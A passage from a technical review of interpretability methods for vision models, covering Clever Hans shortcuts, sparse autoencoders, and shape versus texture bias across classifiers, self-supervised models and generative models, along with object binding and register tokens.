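The TCAV score is harder to transfer. With a linear probe on the same layer as the concept vector v, S is the dot product of the category's weights and v. This is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score also depends on the arbitrary shift in the probe's weights. If v is (1, 0) in the example above, S for category A is 1 with the first probe and −1 with the second, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0. Taking v from an earlier layer would let S vary between images, but the shift could still change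 S.

Replacing the class score with similarity doesn't help much at the final layer either, because S then becomes f(x) · v, which is just the strength of the concept in the image's representation. S may be more informative in earlier layers, where it would measure how the concept affects the final representation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can represent two images as similar because of something irrelevant that they share. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for it in SimCLR, Barlow Twins, CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which is CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. They call all four models unsupervised, although CLIP and PubMedCLIP learned from captions.

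Their method, BiLRP, explains the similarity of two different images. If r_ik is the contribution of patch i in the first image to unit k, and r′_jk is the same for patch j in the second, then

contribution of the pair (i, j) = Σ_k r_ik r′_jk

In the three-pixel network, a second image with the values (2, 0, 1) has the representation (4, 1), so its similarity to the first image is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1, or 13. The pair of first pixels contributes 2 × 4, or 8, and the remaining pixel pairs contribute 5. This calculation uses no probe, so the result describes only the network.

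PubMedCLIP's similarity scores for chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came largely from text printed on the scans. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. In pictures of fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. A person in the middle of a photograph is often visible in both crops, which helps SimCLR and Barlow Twins match the crops, and text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption.

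These maps show only a few pairs of images, so Kauffmann and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour causes errors. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of each network (all ResNet-50s) to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added a logo to every truck picture and kept only the fish pictures that contained people.

| Network | Trucks (%) | Trucks with logo (%) | Fish (%) | Fish with people (%) |
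|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results agree well with the maps, since the logo mainly affected CLIP. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on pictures with the logo recovered to 85.0%. The fish results are less clear. Fish may simply be harder to recognise in pictures with people, which would explain why the supervised network also lost 2.0 points. Barlow Twins lost much more than that, at 7.5 points, but the losses for SimCLR (3.6) and CLIP (2.7) were closer to the supervised network's.

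The X-ray experiment is weaker evidence about how PubMedCLIP was trained, because any classifier trained on these data could do well by recognising a scan's source, whatever network supplied the representations. One of the two sources supplied every positive scan, and the other supplied about 94% of the negative training scans. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's representations was 88.6% accurate on all the test scans but 75.2% accurate on those from the source of the positive scans. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases from that source, though there were only 25 of these.

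Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in a manufacturing-defect detector that compares pixels directly. When they shrank the images with a smoother method, the detector missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such behaviour in every anomaly detector it tested, although Kauffmann and colleagues present their findings as the first of this kind in unsupervised learning. Their evidence about networks that supply representations for other tasks is new. Earlier work had found the problem in classifiers too, which also use the logo on garbage trucks.

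### Feature visualisation and ablation

Feature visualisation starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to make a unit, feature or concept vector more active. The method needs only an activation and a way to calculate how each pixel affects that activation, so it works the same way on a self-supervised network as on a classifier. Colin and colleagues included such images in their experiment for all six models, and Thasarathan and colleagues used them to compare one dictionary entry across three models. It is still unclear whether the images help people as much for DINOv2 as for a classifier. Even for the classifier InceptionV1, natural photographs helped people more than these images did.

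In a diffusion model, the experimenter also has to choose a denoising step. In a GAN, the search would have to change the latent code instead of the pixels.

Researchers can also read concepts from single units. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used the signs of units' values to detect 12 broad ImageNet categories, such as primates and furniture. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random example from the category scores higher than a random example from outside it. The best unit exceeded 0.70 for 11 categories in a supervised transformer and for 9 in DINOv2. Choosing the best of hundreds of units will produce some high values by chance, particularly for categories with few examples. The models differed more in how many units exceeded 0.70. For primates, for example, 107 units did so in the supervised model and 30 in DINOv2. The categories come from ImageNet labels, which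 again favours the supervised model.

Ablation switches off part of a network so that researchers can look for the effect in its output. This works well for GANs because the effect is visible in the generated image, as the experiments with tree and door units showed. A self-supervised network outputs only a representation. Researchers could measure how much the representation changes, but that wouldn't identify what information was lost. They could also measure a probe's accuracy, as Kauffmann and colleagues did after removing CLIP's text channels, but the result would depend on the probe's categories.

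### Sparse autoencoders on three image networks

SAEs need only activations, so researchers can train them on almost any network, but the features may be more useful for some networks than for others. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. It then trained linear classifiers on either the SAE features or the original representations, and tested them on ImageNet and four altered versions of it. The table shows the change in accuracy from using SAE features instead of the original representations.

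| Test images | DINOv2 (points) | CLIP (points) | ResNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The paper's results on unfamiliar images are mixed, although it describes the SAE features as better than the original representations. Averaged over the four altered sets, accuracy with the SAE features was lower by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet. The SAEs therefore kept most of the information that the classifiers needed, but lost some of what helps with unfamiliar styles. They worked worst on the ResNet, which the paper suggests may be because it was trained only on ImageNet. Strong sparsity also reduced accuracy more for CLIP than for DINOv2, so settings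 that suit one network may not suit another.

A second test asks whether DINOv2's features correspond to broader groups of ImageNet categories. It takes all the categories that activate a feature, finds the smallest group in the WordNet hierarchy that contains them, and calculates

coverage = categories that activate the feature / all ImageNet categories in the group

A feature that fires on both kinds of whale in ImageNet, and nothing else, has a coverage of 1. If it also fired on one breed of dog, the smallest group would include all the dogs, and coverage would fall below 0.03. Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, including matches for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. That is only about 0.1% of the features, but far more than the 6 found among the same number of random directions. None of the original units had coverage that high.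 The paper reports these counts only for DINOv2.

The same paper also steers Stable Diffusion using SAE features in the model's text encoder, unlike the studies that trained SAEs on a diffusion model's image network.

### Language features for image encoders

SAE features for images are hard to name, whereas many language-model features already have written labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse those labels for images. A small linear network, the projector, converts each patch representation from an image encoder into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, and the projector learns to minimise

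loss = error in the answer or caption + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

e is the language model's representation of a patch, and SAE(e) is the reconstruction of e by an autoencoder trained only on text. The second term trains the projector to make patches look like combinations of language features. If a patch activates a feature labelled "cat", researchers can use that label for the patch.

With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2 2B, the added term roughly tripled how often one of the three most active features matched something in the picture. The match partly results from the training, so it shows that a linear map can translate DINOv2's representations into labelled language features, but not that DINOv2 has those features itself.

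Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the patch that most activated an object's feature lay inside the box drawn around the object. It did so 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image, and 20.1% for CLIP. If the box covered 20% of the image, a random patch would fall inside it about 20% of the time, so CLIP may have done little better than chance. The order is consistent with the models' training losses, since CLIP's loss scores only a summary of the whole image, while I-JEPA's loss and part of DINOv2's apply to individual patches. But CLIP did better with a larger language model, so the score doesn't depend on the encoder alone.

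Finally, they edited patches by adding or subtracting a feature's direction and prompted the language model to describe the image. In one picture, replacing the "cat" direction with the "dog" direction led it to describe a dog on the couch. A language model rated 100 such edits from 0 (failed) to 2 (worked without invented details). The baselines edited CLIP with SAEs trained on images.

| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
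|---|---|---|
| Best baseline for each task | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Language features, DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Language features, I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Language features, CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2 without the added loss term | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The added term was essential for DINOv2. With CLIP, however, language features performed much worse than the image-trained SAEs, so they are a poor replacement when the encoder doesn't preserve location information.

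### What each method needs

In the table, "would need" marks uses that follow from a method's requirements and not from an experiment.

| Method | Requires | Classifiers | Self-supervised models | Language-supervised models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | A number to explain | Work unchanged | Work adapted, with similarity or a probe | Work adapted, with similarity or a probe | Tried on units of small variational autoencoders, with maps that were hard to interpret; image generators would need a score for the picture |
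| TCAV | Activations, example images and a score | Works unchanged | Would need a probe or similarity | Would need a probe or similarity | Would need a score for the picture |
| Feature visualisation | An activation and its dependence on the input | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Works adapted in diffusion models, at a chosen step; GANs would need a search over latent codes |
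| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Work unchanged | Work unchanged | Work unchanged | Work adapted in diffusion models, to steps and blocks |
| Ablation | An output that reveals the effect | Works unchanged | Would need a probe or a measure of change in the representation | Works adapted, with a probe | Works on GANs, where the picture reveals the effect |

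## Which findings about classifiers hold for other models?

Only some well-known findings about classifiers hold widely for other models. ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Self-supervised networks do too, but this bias depends more on how researchers alter the training images than on the objective. Text-to-image generators used as classifiers rely more on shape. Features in classifiers usually progress from edges in early layers to objects in later ones, and this order is roughly reversed in GANs. Supervised, contrastive and language-supervised transformers all encode which patches belong to the same object, while masked autoencoders do so weakly if at all.

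### Texture bias in classifiers

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

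Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. It was 95.9% for people, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other ImageNet classifiers.

Convolutional networks can learn to use shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. Training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to encourage this, because small patches are often enough to classify them. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those.

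### Augmentation and objective

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test on networks trained with other objectives. They froze each network's convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet labels, so every network could name the objects. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. For BigBiGAN, a GAN with an added encoder that turns images into latent codes, they tested the encoder.

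| Training | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching altered copies (Exemplar) | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| Labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 |
| Predicting rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

All six models prefer texture to shape, so the finding that classifiers prefer texture also holds for these objectives. SimCLR appears to have a higher shape bias than the ordinary classifier, but a classifier trained on images cropped, blurred and colour-distorted in the same way has an even higher one. These alterations therefore seem to explain SimCLR's higher shape bias better than its contrastive loss does.

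Augmentation can reverse a classifier's preference for texture over shape. Hermann and colleagues raised a supervised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% with colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The ratio can be misleading, though. SimCLR gave only 3.8 points more shape answers than the ordinary classifier but 18.8 points fewer texture answers. Its higher shape bias comes mostly from recognising fewer textures rather than more shapes. The new final layers may also favour texture because they were trained on ImageNet labels, in which case the score reflects these layers as well as the frozen network.

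A model biased toward texture can still represent shape. Linear probes on the last convolutional stage of a supervised ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66.2% of images whose shape and texture conflicted, and the texture in 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%.

### Language-supervised models

CLIP can name objects without new layers by comparing an image with written category names. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP transformer but only 21% for CLIP's ResNet-50, almost the same as for an ImageNet ResNet-50. Captions alone evidently don't remove texture bias. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models had a higher shape bias than supervised models of the same architecture, by 7% for one architecture and 12% for the other, though the CLIP models were also trained on different images.

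Fine-tuning experiments give somewhat better evidence about the effect of the objective. The shape bias of a large CLIP transformer fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet labels. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also reports a decline after fine-tuning with the usual supervised loss, but contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet preserved the shape bias. Both methods used ImageNet images, so the loss probably matters here. However, contrastive fine-tuning resembles CLIP's original training, so it might change the model less.

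### How a generator classifies

A text-to-image model can classify a picture if we ask which caption best explains it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the picture and had the model remove it once for each category, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the category's name. They repeated this at many noise levels and chose the category c with the smallest value of

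average over t of w_t ‖x − x̂(x_t, c)‖²

Here x is the image, x_t is the image with noise level t, and x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean image. The weight w_t = exp(−7t) makes errors count for less at higher noise levels. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category is the one under which the image is most probable. A small denoising error for a category roughly indicates that the image is highly probable under it.

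The weights given to different noise levels can change a diffusion classifier's answer. Suppose a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, and the classifier uses two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. The errors at these levels are 4 and 20 for "cat", and 3 and 30 for "elephant". With equal weights, the totals are 24 and 33, so the classifier picks "cat", which has the lower error. With weights of exp(−0.7) and exp(−3.5), the totals are 2.59 and 2.40, so it picks "elephant". *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) argues that no fixed weighting suits every model and task, so it would be useful to know how much a diffusion model's shape bias varies with the weighting.

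Parti, the third generator, is autoregressive and can calculate an image's probability directly, without adding noise. The table gives the shape bias and the average accuracy on 17 datasets of unusual or distorted images.

| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on unusual images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80 | 55 |
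| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57 | 57 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78 | 43 |

The generators scored in the same range as individual people (92% to 99%), so the texture bias found in classifiers clearly doesn't hold for them in this test. But the comparison with CLIP depends heavily on the prompts. Each generator used one prompt. CLIP scored 57% with 80 prompts but 80% with one, which is much closer to the generators' scores.

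The last two rows are a control for the noise. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet pictures with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test pictures, and to 78% when they added noise to the test pictures too. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape, so a network that learns from noisy pictures has to rely more on shape. The 57% is the better measure of the effect of training, but the 78% is fairer to compare with the results for diffusion models, since they also classify noisy pictures.

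Noise therefore explains much of the difference between diffusion models and classifiers, even without a generative objective. It can't explain Parti's 92%, since Parti doesn't use noise. Jaini and colleagues mention generative training, the data and the language model as other possible causes. Image size might also contribute, because they shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes fine texture. But Stable Diffusion received 512 × 512 pictures and still scored 93%.

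The method of classification may matter as much as the training. BigBiGAN's encoder also comes from a generative model, but it relied more on texture than shape when Hermann and colleagues tested it with newly trained final layers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies networks that both classify and generate. The purely generative version gave erratic answers to the conflicting images because its classification layer was untrained.

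A generator with a high shape bias still represents texture, since it has to represent an elephant's skin to draw an elephant. The 99% shape bias shows only that when shape and texture conflict, the caption that matches the shape usually fits the picture better.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Texture is one example of a shortcut, a cue that works on the training images but fails elsewhere. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because their objective requires them to model the whole input. The paper used diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text, and found that their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data improved more with scale than that of ordinary classifiers.

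*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports less favourable results from a comparison of Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. The diffusion model was better at matching attributes to the right objects, but it relied much more on the background and on shortcuts involving the size and order of objects. A subset of the tests gave similar results for Stable Diffusion 3.

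Modelling the whole input could explain both findings. The denoising error includes every part of the picture, so a generator can't base its decision on one small patch of texture. But if the object covers only a tenth of the picture, most of the error comes from the background, and the model may choose a caption that fits the background instead of the object.

### Is the original finding correct?

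Researchers still disagree about whether even ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that test images combining one object's shape with another's texture show the texture everywhere, including the background, but the shape only once. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection, since removing the background texture substantially raised shape bias across 86 networks.

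Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They divided pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They smoothed pictures to reduce texture and made them grey to remove colour. The table shows the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
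|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Supervised transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Supervised transformer (DeiT) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that classifiers depend mainly on local shape. They found that CLIP came closest to people, and they attribute this to its training with captions. But DeiT, a supervised transformer of the same size, was only a few points behind. A better training recipe also greatly reduced the ResNet-50's dependence on local shape, although the model still learned from labels. By this measure too, the objective seems to matter less than other parts of the training.

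Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid may simply do more damage than smoothing. To allow for this, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated how much information about the category each alteration destroys. They described the pictures with fixed, hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

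1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75. When blurring and a smooth distortion of shape did about equal damage, all five convolutional classifiers lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture. But Jiang and colleagues derived the scale, using up to 512 dimensions, from the same 800 clean pictures that serve as its reference, so some of the separation between clean categories is probably overfitting. The measure may also partly reflect any change to a picture.

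Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed models pure shapes, such as clocks, and pure textures, such as the surface of a strawberry, in separate images instead of combining them. They scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so a correct second guess scored ½. The ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference. Texture accounted for 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images.

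Three contrastive ResNet-50s preferred shape significantly more than a baseline classifier did, a difference that the older test missed. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 transformers also preferred shape. But the baseline classifier was trained only on random crops, so the contrastive networks' stronger preference for shape could again come from their augmentation. Kim and colleagues also used different objects for shape and texture, so their scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model prefers shape.

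These disputes cast more doubt on the size of the bias in each model than on its cause. In the controlled comparisons, changing the augmentation or the training recipe usually affects the bias more than changing the objective does.

### From edges to objects

Geirhos and colleagues describe a common account in which a classifier combines edges into shapes such as wheels and car windows, and then combines those shapes into a car. Network Dissection broadly supports this account, since units that respond to objects are most common near the end of the convolutional layers. The last step is less certain, because a classifier can recognise many objects by their texture without assembling their parts.

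Shape can also become harder to read from a classifier's later layers. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, Hermann and colleagues could identify its shape from the convolutional layers of an AlexNet classifier with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for texture. Accuracy for shape fell in the fully connected layers that follow.

The first part of the account probably holds for self-supervised encoders, since Vielhaben and colleagues found that differently trained transformers are more alike in their early layers than in their late ones. A masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct pixels, so its last layers needn't resemble a classifier's. Dissecting each layer of a classifier and a self-supervised network with the same architecture would test this more directly.

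The dissected GANs roughly reverse this order. Their middle layers represent objects, and layers near the end represent materials, edges and colours. A diffusion model both receives and produces pixels, so it has no single order, but in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, colour and texture depend mostly on the later blocks, as in the GANs.

### Which patches belong to the same object?

The best-known finding about object outlines comes from DINO, a self-supervised model. Caron and colleagues reported in 2021 that DINO's attention maps outline the main objects in a picture, although training never included outlines, and that this was less clear in supervised transformers. That difference doesn't prove that classifiers fail to group patches into objects.

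*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tests whether one can tell from the representations of two image patches if they belong to the same object. This information was reliably present in DINO, CLIP and classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, but much weaker in MAE. Removing it from the activations made the model perform worse, which suggests that the model uses it.

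The two findings are compatible. An attention map shows which patches a network uses for a particular purpose, and a classifier may encode which patches form a dog without attending to the whole dog. The weak result for MAE is more surprising, because information about where an object ends should help the model fill in the object's missing parts. MAE may encode this information in a form that the probes can't detect.

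High accuracy on pairs of patches can also hide an important limit. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that the probability of recognising two patches as parts of one object falls with the distance d between them, approximately as

p(d) = floor + (p(0) − floor) × exp(−d/range)

If the probability starts at 0.95, with a floor of 0.55 and a range of 4 patches, it would be 0.70 for patches 4 apart and 0.57 for patches 12 apart. The range didn't depend on the object's size, so grouping was weaker for large objects. The floor reflects the object's category, and the networks were more likely to group two separate dogs than a dog and a chair.

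The pattern was about equally strong in CLIP and DINO, but near chance in MAE. The networks thus seem to represent something closer to "nearby and similar" than to a complete outline of each object. The results don't cover GANs or diffusion models.

### Stray tokens in the background

A few unusual patches can also make attention maps misleading. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some patches are represented by vectors with very large norms, or lengths. These patches mostly lie in uninformative areas such as plain background, and the network reuses them for internal calculations, so an attention map may highlight empty sky.

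Stray tokens disrupted the attention maps of both supervised and self-supervised transformers. Darcet and colleagues solved this problem by training the network with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The network then used the registers for its calculations, and its attention maps became smoother, like those of the original DINO. DINO is self-supervised and had clear maps without registers, so self-supervision doesn't always cause the problem. Some of the difference between DINO's attention maps and those of other models may therefore come from stray tokens and not from how well each model groups objects.

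*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that language transformers also have high-norm tokens, which are called attention sinks because other tokens attend to them so strongly. The paper traces the high-norm tokens in vision transformers to particular neurons and removes the problem without retraining by editing those neurons' activations. Since these tokens appear in models trained with labels, in self-supervised models and in language models, they probably depend more on how transformers compute than on any one training objective.

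Outlier tokens are hard to count fairly across models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) rechecks the finding on several architectures and defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. This rule selects about 4 of every 196 patches even in a model with no unusual patches, so only the gap between the norms of the selected patches and those of the others can show whether a model has the problem.

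Patch tokens with very large norms can also dominate a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may learn features for these tokens unless researchers rescale or exclude them. Such features would fire on blank background, and someone looking at the images that activate them most could mistake them for detectors of sky or walls.
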